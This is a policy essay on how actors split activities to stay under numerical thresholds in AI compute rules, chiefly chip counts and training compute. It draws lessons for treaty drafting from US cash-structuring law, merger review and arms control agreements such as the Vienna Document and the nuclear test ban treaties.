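# Threshold splitting and aggregation rules in AI agreements

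## Thresholds in AI rules and the ways to stay under them

Threshold splitting means dividing an activity into parts so that each part stays below the number at which a rule begins to apply. For example, a rule might require a license for any purchase of more than 1,000 AI chips, the specialized processors for training and running AI models. A buyer who wants 2,700 chips could place three orders of 900, none of which needs a license, and end up with 2.7 times the threshold quantity.

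Whether the buyer has broken the rule depends on its wording. If it covers "any purchase" and has no further provisions, the buyer probably hasn't broken it. Drafters have two main remedies. An aggregation rule specifies which separate parts to add together before comparing the total with the threshold. Here it might add up all orders by one buyer within twelve months. An intent rule forbids dividing an order to stay under 1,000, whatever the total. Either remedy has to fit the regulated object, which is the thing the rule counts. AI rules count chips, facilities, training runs (the long computations that produce a model) or developers, and a rule on any of these can fail in the same way as the rule on chip orders.

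### Why rules have thresholds

A threshold spares small users. In California's law on the developers of the most capable models, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature says it wants to track the frontier of AI "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, argues that a high enough threshold misses universities and individual researchers altogether, because training an advanced model costs millions of dollars.

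Thresholds also save inspectors' time by keeping small hardware such as gaming PCs off their list. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants states to ban the building of superintelligence, published a draft agreement for such a ban. Under the draft, states would move every sizable cluster of AI chips into monitored facilities, which according to MIRI's *Summary* must be few enough to monitor. The cutoff is the capacity of 16 Nvidia H100 chips per cluster. Hardware of that size cost roughly $500,000 in 2025 and is about what a well-funded university lab owns, so most household and personal use falls below the cutoff.

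A numerical threshold is convenient because people can tell in advance whether they will cross it, but this also makes it easy to stay under. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and to aim, where possible, for ones that let a developer know before training starts whether the law will apply. A developer can use the same information to work out how much to cut to stay under the threshold. Crossing a threshold also brings the whole burden at once. In the chip example, buying the 1,001st chip means applying for a license for the whole purchase, with the delay and the risk of refusal, while splitting the order into two invoices costs almost nothing.

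Businesses quickly notice ways to stay under a threshold. On November 19, 2026, a US rule took effect requiring a license for advanced chips bound for data centers that supply more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client alert published the same day, advised operators with several sites to check whether the rule would count those sites together, and to consider separating the computing power that serves these customers from the rest. Such advice is lawful and ordinary, and any rule with a numerical threshold will prompt it.

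### Compute, chip capacity and TPP

AI rules use two quantities that are easy to confuse. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to make a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Chip capacity is a speed, measured in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares compute to the distance a car has traveled, so chip capacity corresponds to the car's speed. The H100, a data center chip that drafters use as a reference, performs up to 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At that rate, one H100 performs about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP in a day, and sixteen would need about a week to reach 10^22.

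Developers usually build a model in several stages, sometimes at several sites. Cumulative training compute is the total compute used to build the model, and rules differ on how much of that total they count.

For capacity, a bare count of chips is a poor measure, because 900 new chips can outperform 1,000 old ones. Drafters therefore convert different chips into a common unit. An H100-equivalent is the capacity of one H100. US export control officials use total processing performance (TPP), and If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book by two of MIRI's leaders, gives the formula in a version of the treaty draft:

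TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS stands for trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. The factor of two is there because each operation is a multiplication followed by an addition. An H100 performs 495 trillion of these operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840. Sixteen H100s have a combined TPP of 16 × 15,840 = 253,440.

The combined speed of sixteen H100s is 16 × 990 = 15,840 trillion FLOP per second, which is the same number as the TPP of one H100. A drafter who mistakenly copies that figure into a clause written in TPP sets the limit at one chip instead of sixteen.

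Some thresholds apply to individual chips. A January 2026 rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) allowed case-by-case license review for exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, such as Nvidia's H200 (Federal Register 2026). Such a threshold sorts chips by type but does not by itself limit how much capacity a buyer collects. Limiting capacity requires a threshold on the total, which is the only kind a buyer can stay under by splitting.

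### Thresholds in force and proposed

The thresholds in the table below come from laws, one export control rule and one treaty proposal. The status of the EU AI Act comes from *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI after training.

| Instrument | Threshold | What it counts | Legal status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Cumulative training compute of a model | In force |
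| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Training compute of a model, including later modifications | In force, with further deadlines in 2027 |
| California SB 53, stricter duties | $500 million in yearly revenue | A developer together with its affiliates | As above |
| US remote access rule | 12,000,000 TPP | Computing power that one data center, or several linked ones, supplies to the customers concerned | In force since November 19, 2026; public comments open until January 19, 2027 |
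| MIRI treaty draft | 16 H100-equivalents | AI chips in one cluster | Proposal |
| MIRI treaty draft | 10^22 FLOP (monitoring), 10^23 (ban on post-training), 10^24 (ban on any training) | Training runs | Proposal |

The remote access threshold is equivalent to just under 758 H100s, about 47 times the cluster limit in MIRI's draft. The training thresholds differ even more, with California's set at 10,000 times the level at which MIRI would begin monitoring. In the draft, "post-training" means further training after a model's first large run.

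The consequences of crossing a threshold vary as much as the thresholds themselves. Above 10^25 FLOP, the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk and places extra duties on its developer. California mostly requires published documents and incident reports. The remote access rule requires a license, and MIRI's draft goes as far as prohibition. Stricter consequences create more reason to split, so a treaty that bans an activity outright is likely to prompt more ingenious evasion than a law that requires a report.

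Governments can also repeal thresholds. In 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced a reporting requirement for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and President Trump revoked the order when he took office.

No AI treaty in force as of December 2026 contains a compute or chip threshold. The nearest candidate is the framework convention on AI that the Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organization, opened for signature in September 2024. It needs ratification by five parties, at least three of them Council of Europe members (Wahl, *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*). In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union, so the convention has yet to enter into force. Its articles on scope, duties and follow-up concern human rights, democracy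 and the rule of law, and none of them depends on an amount of compute. The EU has declared that it will apply the convention to private companies through the AI Act, which does contain a compute threshold, but other parties would not have to adopt that threshold.

Washington and Beijing have agreed only to a forum for talks and a general principle. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September 2026 they agreed to hold talks under the name Super Intelligence Dialogue. After the two presidents met in November, the US Treasury secretary announced an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Aggregation rules for an AI treaty therefore exist only as proposals, and practical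 experience with such clauses comes from domestic law, export controls and treaties on other subjects.

### Ways of dividing

An activity can be cut along at least six lines.

- By order. This is the buyer with three orders of 900. If the orders go to three sellers, no seller sees more than one. A chip registry, a record of each AI chip's owner and location that someone updates whenever the chip is sold, moved or scrapped, would put the orders side by side.

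- By site. A thousand H100s in one data center have a TPP of 15,840,000, well above the US remote access threshold. Five hundred in each of two data centers have 7,920,000 apiece. The US rule answers this by adding up linked data centers, meaning separate facilities networked to work as one.

- By stage of training. A developer spends 8 × 10^25 FLOP on pre-training, the first large run on general data, and 4 × 10^25 on later refinement. Each stage lies under California's 10^26, and the model has taken 1.2 × 10^26. SB 53 counts the later stages for this reason.

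- By company. Two firms under common control, which means that one owner or group directs both, each buy 900 chips, or each report $300 million in revenue. SB 53 adds up the revenue of affiliates. Firms that merely cooperate are a harder matter.

- By country. A group keeps 900 chips in each of three countries, and each national authority sees a buyer under the limit. A treaty faces this problem among its parties, whose authorities may not share records, and again with states that never joined. MIRI's draft starts with the United States and China and does not oblige them to enforce its ban on outsiders, only to assist reasonable measures or at least not to impede them.

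- By time. The buyer takes 900 chips a year for three years, and a rule that counts by calendar year never finds more than 900. A developer can likewise stop a training run and resume it months later.

A group could combine these ways of splitting, for example by ordering through three subsidiaries in three countries over three years and networking the data centers afterwards. A clause that adds up sites but ignores who owns them would miss most of this.

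These methods also differ in cost and difficulty. Extra invoices are nearly free and a subsidiary costs some legal fees, but training one model across distant sites is a serious engineering problem. *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a spring 2024 essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, called it "no easy feat" even for Google and OpenAI. The essay also pointed to a Google DeepMind method that made such training more practical, and suggested that universities might one day pool their clusters this way. Evaders would probably try the easier methods first and turn to distributed training as the techniques improve.

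### Splitting and doing less

A buyer who needs 900 chips and buys 900 has not split anything, and a developer who plans a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, finds a better method and finishes at 8 × 10^25 has not either. Both kept their activity to a scale that the drafters chose to leave alone, which thresholds are partly meant to encourage. An activity has been split only if it has other parts and the total exceeds the threshold.

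Ansari reports four techniques, which the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos identified, for reaching frontier capability under a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller pre-trained model, reusing components of existing models, expanding an existing model, and using unusually large amounts of compute each time the finished model answers. The first three build on compute used in earlier training, which an aggregation rule could count. The fourth uses the extra compute after training, so a rule that adds up training runs will not catch it, however well drafted. In Ansari's illustration, a model that samples many answers and reasons at length might need only 10^24 FLOP of training to reach a capability that would otherwise take 10^26.

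Growth is a difficult case. A university might buy 900 chips and, two years later, use a new grant to buy another 900. Because it didn't plan to buy 1,800, an intent rule would not apply, but an aggregation rule with a long enough window would. One reason to count the purchases together is that 1,800 chips can do the same work whatever their owner intended, but doing so puts paperwork on the kind of user the threshold was supposed to spare.

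There is disagreement over whether compute thresholds are worth having. Hyperdimensional objects that compute is a cost developers already want to cut, so a fixed threshold would soon cover much of the industry, while a rising one would cover only the largest firms and miss smaller firms that reach the same capabilities with less compute. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, acknowledges that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk but defends it as the most suitable initial filter available, because it can be measured early and verified by outsiders. An aggregation rule cannot settle this dispute, because it corrects how compute is counted, and compute may still be the wrong thing to measure.

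## Adding up the parts or punishing the intent: what cash reporting law shows

A drafter who wants to stop splitting has to decide early whether to add the parts together, forbid splitting itself, or do both. US cash reporting law has done both for decades, so there is a long record of which conduct each approach catches and whom it hurts.

Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, a bank must send the Treasury a currency transaction report when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash. The customer needs no permission for the transaction, but some people still take great trouble to avoid the report because tax and criminal investigators can read it.

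### What a bank has to add up

Under the US aggregation rule, 31 CFR 1010.313, a bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it "has knowledge that they are by or on behalf of any person" and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. All of the bank's domestic branches count as one bank. Deposits made at night, on a weekend or on a holiday count toward the next business day, so $6,000 deposited on Saturday and $5,000 deposited on Monday total $11,000. The bank adds up cash in and cash out separately, so a customer who deposits $6,000 and withdraws $6,000 on the same day does not exceed the threshold.

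Any aggregation rule has to settle whose transactions to add, over what period, and what the person doing the adding must know. The cash rule adds transactions made "by or on behalf of any person", which covers three employees who each carry $9,000 to the bank for the same shop. It is harder to decide whether to combine the transactions of separate companies with one owner. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that runs the reporting system, considered a man with three businesses at one bank and wrote that the answer "depends upon all of the facts and circumstances involved". Rules on affiliated AI developers face the same difficulty.

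The knowledge condition protects a bank that could not have known, but it raises the question of whose knowledge counts. One money transmitter asked FinCEN about a customer who had given cash to two of its agents on the same day. Neither agent knew of the other payment, but the company knew of both. FinCEN started its answer from what the institution knows, which makes a central record more important than what any one clerk can see.

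If a shop owner deposits $9,000 in cash at each of three branches of her bank on Monday, all into one account, the bank adds the deposits together and files a report on $27,000, whatever her reasons. If she instead deposits $9,000 a day on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, no day's total passes $10,000 and the bank doesn't have to file a report. She also avoids a report by using three different banks on Monday, because no bank has to add another bank's deposits to its own.

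A one-week window would catch the Monday-to-Wednesday version, but it would also catch every shop that banks $2,500 a day, the kind of customer the threshold exempts. Congress chose a looser standard than a fixed window for cash carried across the border. Travelers must report carrying more than $10,000 "at one time", and the U.S. Code lets the Treasury define that phrase to include "closely related events". This standard is harder to evade than a calendar-day rule, but an honest traveler can't be sure when two trips are closely related.

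### The offense of structuring

The bank has the duty to report, so a customer who kept every deposit small broke no duty of her own. Several federal appeals courts did not regard the practice as a crime, according to *Structuring*, an archived page from the U.S. Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors. Congress responded in October 1986 with an intent rule, 31 USC 5324.

The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* now forbids certain acts done "for the purpose of evading" the reporting requirements. These include causing a bank not to file a report or to file a false one, and structuring a transaction, the legal term for splitting it. The definition of structuring in the Code of Federal Regulations covers cash in any amount, at one or more institutions, on one or more days, even if the total never exceeds $10,000 at any single bank on any single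 day.

The intent rule covers both of the shop owner's ways around the aggregation rule, splitting the cash over three days or among three banks, if she meant to avoid the report. The same deposits are lawful if she was only depositing each day's takings. A conviction can bring up to five years in prison, or up to ten if she was also breaking another US law or if the structuring was part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in twelve months.

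### *Ratzlaf v. United States*

The wording of an intent rule determines how much a prosecutor has to prove, and Congress got this wrong the first time. In October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a $160,000 blackjack debt at a casino in Reno, Nevada. He returned with $100,000 in cash to pay part of it, and a casino official told him that the casino would have to report any cash payment above $10,000 but could take a cashier's check without a report. The casino then had an employee take him to local banks, where he bought checks for less than $10,000 each.

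The dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) adds details showing how both rules applied to the same trip. Ratzlaf paid off $76,000 with eight checks of $9,500 each. At some banks he and his wife each asked for a check, then canceled when the bank said it would have to file a report. The aggregation rule applied within each bank, and the couple got around it by going to the next one.

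Ratzlaf admitted that he had split the payments to avoid the reports. The dispute was over the word "willfully." The penalty for structuring was then in a separate section that punished anyone "willfully violating" the reporting laws. The trial judge told the jury that the government had to prove that Ratzlaf knew of the banks' duty to report and tried to evade it, but not that he knew structuring was a crime. The jury convicted him, and the appeals court upheld the verdict. Nine other appeals courts had read the law the same way.

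The Supreme Court reversed the judgment by five votes to four. Justice Ginsburg reasoned that the structuring section already required a purpose of evading the reports, so the word "willfully" had to add a further requirement, which was knowledge that structuring was unlawful. She gave counterexamples to the government's claim that nobody structures cash innocently. A small business owner might bring $9,500 to the bank twice a week instead of a larger sum once, to reduce the risk of a tax audit. Others might fear that a report would attract burglars, or want to hide their wealth from a former spouse. The law had also long tolerated splitting elsewhere. Under the Stamp Act of 1862, which taxed checks of $20 or more, a debtor could lawfully pay $20 with two untaxed $10 checks.

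Justice Blackmun, dissenting, answered that ignorance of the law is ordinarily no defense, and that a person who splits tens of thousands of dollars to avoid a report already knows that the law regulates such cash. He explained that the confusion arose because the duty to report fell on the bank. When the same person must report and must not evade reporting, knowing about one duty amounts to knowing about the other. Here, a customer could know about the bank's duty without knowing that the law forbade her to evade the report. The Treasury proposed making banks tell customers about this prohibition but withdrew the proposal in 1989.

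According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the decision forced prosecutors to drop many pending cases, because investigators generally had not collected evidence of what suspects knew about the structuring law. Courts also applied the ruling retroactively, and people already convicted began to petition for relief. In September 1994, about eight months after the decision, Congress gave the structuring section its own penalty clause, which left out the word "willfully". Since then prosecutors have had to prove that the defendant knew of the bank's reporting duty and meant to evade it, but not that the defendant knew structuring was illegal.

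The drafters of an intent rule for AI chips would face the same choice. They could require only that the buyer split an order to stay under the threshold, or also that the buyer knew splitting was forbidden. If they use a vague word instead, a court may have to choose years later, after investigators have been collecting the wrong evidence. The 1994 amendment also had a drawback. It adopted the government's reading of the law in *Ratzlaf*, and the government's lawyer had conceded during argument that this reading would expose the business owner with her $9,500 deposits to prosecution.

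### Seizures of lawful money

People much like Ginsburg's business owner did get into trouble, though most were never prosecuted. Under civil forfeiture, the government can seize money involved in structuring without charging its owner with a crime. A seizure warrant requires only probable cause, and to keep the money the government has to show that a violation more likely than not occurred.

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), examined a random sample of these cases from fiscal years 2012 to 2014. *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017) reports 278 cases in which TIGTA could establish the nature of the money. In 252 of these, or 91%, TIGTA found no evidence that the money came from an illegal source or was involved in other illegal activity. The IRS had identified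 tax violations in 21 of the 252. In the other 231, owners forfeited a total of $17.1 million, an average of about $74,000 per case. Most of the 252 cases involved businesses that handle a lot of cash, such as shops, restaurants and gas stations.

Agents relied mainly on the pattern of transactions. Of the 235 files with usable documents, 209 listed transactions between $9,000 and $10,000. But 68 also included transactions above $10,000, which is odd for someone trying to avoid reports. In 87, the bank had added up a day's transactions and filed a report anyway, usually without the customer's knowledge. Investigators call this "imperfect structuring". In those cases, the government already had at least some of the information the customer was allegedly hiding, because of the aggregation rule.

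The pattern could not show why a customer had kept the amounts small, and agents usually asked only after the seizure, as in 210 of the 229 interviews that TIGTA reviewed. In 141 cases the owner knew that large cash transactions required some kind of form and admitted to deliberately staying under $10,000. In 54 the owner offered a reasonable explanation, such as an insurance policy that restricted cash transactions. In 43 of those, the auditors found no evidence that agents had considered the explanation.

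These figures mix two kinds of harm. Some owners may not have structured anything, while many others probably did break the structuring law, but with honestly earned money. The IRS correctly objected that the law does not require an illegal source. TIGTA answered that the seizure program existed to disrupt criminal enterprises. The 91% figure doesn't show what share of all structurers are otherwise law-abiding, because the sample contained only seizures based mainly on structuring. It would have excluded cases that rested mainly on drug trafficking or money laundering.

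Courts also did little to sort the cases. Only one of the 252 owners took her case to judgment, and she won because the government had missed a filing deadline.

In October 2014 the IRS announced that it would stop seizing lawfully earned money for structuring alone, except in exceptional circumstances. Investigations that led to civil seizures of this kind fell from 171 in fiscal year 2014 to 22 the next year. In July 2019 Congress wrote a similar limit into law. Under the U.S. Code, the IRS may now seize property for structuring only if the property came from an illegal source or somebody structured the money to conceal another crime. The IRS must try to notify the owners within 30 days, and an owner who asks in time can get a court hearing on whether there was probable cause. The limit applies only to the IRS, and structuring lawful money remains a crime.

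### The $10,000 figure in 2025 and 2026

The reporting threshold did not change in 2025, and the regulation still set it at $10,000 in mid-August 2026. In October 2025 two Republican senators introduced a bill to triple it to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years (Senator Kennedy's office, *Kennedy, Tim Scott introduce bill to cut red tape*, 2025). Another bill with the same increase was in committee in January 2026, according to BillTrack50, a legislation tracker. On September 15, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department was considering higher thresholds that would take account of how long a bank has known its customer (PYMNTS, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, 2026).

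The reporting threshold has dropped in one region. *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* (Blankenship, 2026) describes a requirement that certain money services businesses in Texas and New Mexico report cash transactions from $1,000 to $10,000. The statute lets the Treasury order extra reporting in a geographic area, at an amount it chooses, if it has reasonable grounds to think this is necessary to carry out the law or prevent evasion. The intent rule also covers these orders, so a customer who breaks $9,000 into ten payments of $900 to stay under an order's threshold is structuring. This power helps a regulator who suspects splitting in one place and does not want to burden everyone else.

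### Disregarding the arrangement

US merger review uses a third kind of clause. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies planning a deal above a certain value to notify the antitrust authorities and wait before closing it. Companies could try to avoid the filing by splitting one deal into several or passing it through a new subsidiary. Under 16 CFR 801.90, officials disregard any transaction or device that the parties used for the purpose of avoiding the filing duty, and apply the notification rules to the substance of the deal.

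Like the structuring law, this avoidance clause depends on purpose. But the structuring law makes the dividing itself a crime, while the merger clause treats the pieces as one deal and holds the companies to the duties they had from the start. If the license rule for 1,000 chips contained such a clause, a buyer who placed three orders of 900 to avoid the license would need a license for 2,700. The drafter of such a clause doesn't have to predict every method of dividing, as the drafter of an aggregation rule does. But companies with an unusual and honest deal can't be certain how officials will see it.

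| | Aggregation rule (31 CFR 1010.313) | Intent rule (31 USC 5324) | Avoidance clause (16 CFR 801.90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials must show | The parts meet the listed criteria and exceed the threshold together | The person divided the activity in order to avoid the report | The parties used the arrangement in order to avoid the filing |
| Consequence | A report covering the total | Prison, a fine or forfeiture | The ordinary duty applies to the whole deal |
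| Main gap | Divisions outside the criteria, such as a second bank or another day | Cases without evidence of purpose | The same |
| Main cost to honest people | Extra paperwork | Suspicion, and at times the loss of their money | Uncertainty about unusual deals |

An aggregation rule requires no evidence of anyone's state of mind, so a bank's computers can apply it automatically. The other two have no fixed limit that an evader can stay just under, but someone has to investigate each case.

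### What carries over to an agreement between states

Much of the evidence in structuring cases comes from interviewing people. In 166 of TIGTA's 229 interviews, the owner admitted to keeping transactions under $10,000. Interviews with bank employees appeared in 93 of the 235 files. A teller, for example, might remember a customer taking back some of the cash on hearing about the form. The Treasury can also summon a bank's staff to testify under oath in civil investigations.

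Nothing comparable exists for a government. The International Court of Justice hears a dispute only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction. If a state refuses to produce a document, the court can only note the refusal. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, about British warships that struck mines in Albanian waters, Britain withheld naval orders on grounds of secrecy, and the judges drew no conclusion from the refusal.

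The same judgment shows that proof against a state is possible. The court held Albania responsible for the explosions without direct evidence that it knew of the mines. It reasoned that a victim must have more freedom to rely on inference because a state has exclusive control of its territory, and that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania noticing. In an AI agreement, the evidence for such an inference would be the number, location and connections of chips. Under MIRI's proposed limit of 16 H100-equivalents, forty clusters of 15 would suggest deliberate splitting about as strongly as forty deposits of $9,500, while three clusters would prove very little. But if inspectors can see all forty, an aggregation rule can count them as 600 H100-equivalents without anyone having to argue about motives.

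A government accused of splitting would usually have an innocent explanation as well. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, point out that it is hard to supply enough electricity for the largest training runs at a single site, which gives developers a legitimate reason to spread the work over several data centers. A state could give the same reason. It is also unclear whose purpose would count, since one ministry may choose the sites for their power supply while another is glad that each falls below the threshold.

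Intent rules are more promising in domestic law than in the treaty itself. A treaty could oblige each party to make splitting an offense for the companies under its jurisdiction, where domestic courts can compel testimony and seize records. This depends on a government that wants to catch its own companies. If the government is behind the splitting, it would be policing itself, and other parties could rely only on adding up the activity they can detect.

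Computing power is harder to count than cash. Banks handle the money, have a legal duty to report it, and answer to examiners. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the bank examiners' manual, states that transactions at different branches must count together. A company or government that runs its own chips has no such third party. Cloud providers could do the bank's job for rented computing power, but Kryś and colleagues warn that a training run spread across several providers will be difficult to spot unless the providers share information. The shop owner found the same gap by using three banks, and a treaty without a shared chip registry would have it on a larger scale.

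An AI treaty would have to change two features of the cash rule. The rule's knowledge condition is fair to a bank, but a treaty that counted only what a government knew about would reward governments for not looking. A treaty should instead require each party to find out, for example by keeping a registry, and hold it responsible for the total. The rule's breadth would also need rethinking, because a bank that adds up too much only files an unnecessary form, while a treaty that bans large training runs would stop a lawful project. To limit that harm, a treaty could use a broad aggregation rule to trigger reporting and inspection, but require closer examination of whether the parts really worked together before a ban applies.

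An avoidance clause that tests effect instead of purpose could fill the remaining gaps. The parties would disregard any division, whatever the reason for it, that left a group able to use the parts as one. Inspectors can investigate whether a group has that ability with network maps, ownership records and power data. The clause would cover some sites that nobody divided to evade anything. Their owners would have to register, which is a much lighter burden than the accusation of bad faith that an intent test would require.

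## How arms control treaties counted divided activities

A treaty's test for which parts to count together has to work without confessions or subpoenas. Negotiators have written such tests for military exercises, nuclear explosions and nuclear material. An earlier treaty on warships exempted small ships but had no such test, and one party soon designed ships to fit the exemption.

### Warships under 600 tons

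The London Naval Treaty of 1930 set total tonnage limits for Britain, the United States and Japan in each class of warship. Japan could keep 105,500 tons of destroyers, and the other two could keep 150,000 tons each. Article 8 exempted surface warships of 600 tons or less, regardless of their number, armament or speed. It exempted ships between 600 and 2,000 tons only if they had no torpedo tubes, few guns and a top speed of 20 knots or less.

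Japan's navy then designed the Chidori class, torpedo boats of about 535 tons with three 5-inch guns and four torpedo tubes each. A large Japanese destroyer of the time displaced about 1,700 tons and carried six such guns and nine tubes. Three Chidoris together had more guns and more tubes on slightly less tonnage, and Japan could legally build them without counting any of that tonnage toward its total.

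So many weapons made the small hulls top-heavy. In March 1934 one of the boats, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in a storm and about 100 of her crew died. The navy took weapons off the class and stopped building it after four boats.

Japan had already found a similar gap in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the total tonnage of aircraft carriers but did not count carriers of 10,000 tons or less. Japan therefore planned the carrier *Ryūjō* at about 8,000 tons. The 1930 treaty closed this gap by counting carriers of every size. The negotiators left the gap for small surface warships open, although a cap on the combined tonnage of exempt ships would have closed it.

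### Exercises under one command

The Vienna Document commits European states, the United States, Canada and the Central Asian states to be open about their military activities. The current version, adopted by 57 members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), dates from 2011. *The Future of the Vienna Document* (Shakirov, 2019) explains that a state must give 42 days' notice of a land exercise with at least 9,000 troops, 250 battle tanks, 500 armored combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces. At 13,000 troops, it must also invite observers from the other states. The rules cover Central Asia and Europe as far east as the Urals.

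An army can describe one large exercise as several small ones, so the Vienna Document needs a test of what counts as a single exercise. Its fifth chapter counts formations that take part in "the same exercise activity conducted under a single operational command". It also counts the troops involved "at any time during the activity", which means the largest number involved at one moment, so two successive waves of 8,000 troops count as 8,000, not 16,000.

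The state holding the exercise can evade this test because it decides who commands what. It can put two halves of a maneuver under separate headquarters or give them separate names, and other governments cannot see the orders that would show whether one staff directs both.

This became a public dispute over Zapad 2017, an exercise that Russia and Belarus held from September 14 to 20. Russia's defense ministry announced 12,700 troops, 10,200 in Belarus and 2,500 in Russia, according to NATO (2017). Adding the two parts together made no difference, because the part in Belarus was already above the level for notification and the total was 300 short of the level for observers. The dispute was about troops that Russia had not declared as part of Zapad.

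Outside estimates varied widely:

- Giles (2018), in *Russia Hit Multiple Targets with Zapad-2017*, reports an estimate of 45,000 by the analyst Michael Kofman, and a detailed assessment of about 48,000 Russian troops, some 23,000 of them in the areas officially reserved for the exercise.
- RUSI's *Zapad-2017*, by a British defense think tank, reached 65,000 to 70,000 by adding units that it expected to take part, including 9,800 troops on the Kola Peninsula in the far north. NATO's article gives a similar range, 60,000 to 70,000.
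- NATO officials spoke of nearly 100,000 troops from the Arctic to eastern Ukraine, as Nordwall (2017), in *NATO Challenges Russia on Scope of War Games*, reported. Giles found no visible evidence for that figure.

The estimates differ mainly because the analysts added up different activities. NATO's spokesperson argued that the activities across Russia in that week "constituted a single strategic exercise". Russia's ambassador to NATO disputed the alliance's figure and objected to what it counted. Giles has some sympathy with the objection, pointing out that nobody outside the planning staff can be sure which simultaneous activities belonged to Zapad, and that applying the same method to NATO would turn many small, unrelated exercises into one large one.

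That uncertainty matters less than the range of figures suggests. If about 23,000 Russian troops were active in the reserved areas alone, the exercise was some 10,000 above the observer level even without counting units in the Arctic. Russia could still have argued that those troops did not all serve under one command at one time, and the document gives other states no way to disprove that.

Earlier exercises suggest that Russia deliberately kept its announced troop numbers below the threshold. NATO's article lists six annual exercises in Russia's western and southern districts from 2008 to 2017. Russia announced between 8,000 and 12,700 troops for each, and between 11,900 and 12,700 for four of them. In the eastern district, outside the Vienna Document's zone, it announced 100,000 in 2014. After Zapad, the commander of Russia's army told the news agency TASS that Russia had shown only part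 of the exercise, which had used many ranges. War on the Rocks, a defense publication, also describes Russia as habitually declaring numbers just under the threshold and later giving much larger ones. The pattern resembles the repeated cash deposits just under $10,000 in structuring cases, except that no prosecutor could question Russia.

States could also get around the document without splitting an exercise. A state doesn't have to give 42 days' notice of an exercise that surprises its own troops. It only has to give notice when the troops start to move. Russia's chief of staff counted 24 of these large snap exercises by November 2017, and according to the NATO article, some involved about 150,000 troops.

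Shakirov (2019) writes in *Vienna Document Update Awaiting Better Days* that Western officials generally spoke of loopholes rather than violations, because Russia kept to the letter of the document both on snap exercises and on those just under 13,000 troops. Western governments could not have taken the matter to court, because the document is a political agreement and not a treaty, as The Strategist's *Zapad 2017* notes.

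Attempts to repair the text failed. Western states proposed lower thresholds and new measures for snap exercises, but the OSCE decides by consensus, and Russia refused to discuss changes until NATO gave up its policy of containing Russia. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document*, Russia had itself proposed updates several times before 2014, but the United States and its allies showed no interest, mainly because Russia had suspended a separate treaty on conventional forces. In 2019, 34 states offered a joint proposal, according to the U.S. Mission to the OSCE, but they could not adopt it without Russia. In December 2026 the head of Russia's delegation to the Vienna arms control talks questioned whether the OSCE should have any part in a future arms control mechanism (Sputnik's *Russia Questions Whether OSCE Should Be Involved in Arms Control* (2026)).

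The document's third chapter lets any state ask another to explain an unusual military activity, whatever its size, and expect an answer within 48 hours. States used this right during the Ukraine crisis of 2014, and Shakirov records that 27 states carried out 19 verification activities in Ukraine that year. Unidentified armed men nevertheless kept an invited group of military representatives out of Crimea. A right to ask can catch activities that a state has split to stay below a threshold, but only if that state is willing to answer.

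### Explosions close together in time and place

Nuclear explosions were easier for negotiators to write rules for, because an explosion happens at a definite time and place and shakes the ground far away.

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of July 1974 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from testing nuclear weapons above 150 kilotons, the explosive power of 150,000 tons of TNT. *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007), a first-hand recollection in a Russian journal, describes how negotiators finished the text in about three weeks but left the limit blank until Nixon and Brezhnev filled it in when they met in Moscow.

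The treaty had an obvious gap, because a party could call a large explosion peaceful and set it off outside a test site. A 1976 White House paper, *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, called the first treaty incomplete without a second one on explosions for peaceful purposes. The second treaty, the *Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty*, set the same 150-kiloton limit for any individual explosion.

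Soviet engineers wanted to dig canals with rows of nuclear charges fired almost together, and in 1971 they tested this with three 15-kiloton charges. A limit of 150 kilotons on a whole row would have ruled out large projects. With no limit on the row, a party could have hidden a large explosion among smaller ones, because distant instruments have trouble separating explosions that happen almost at once.

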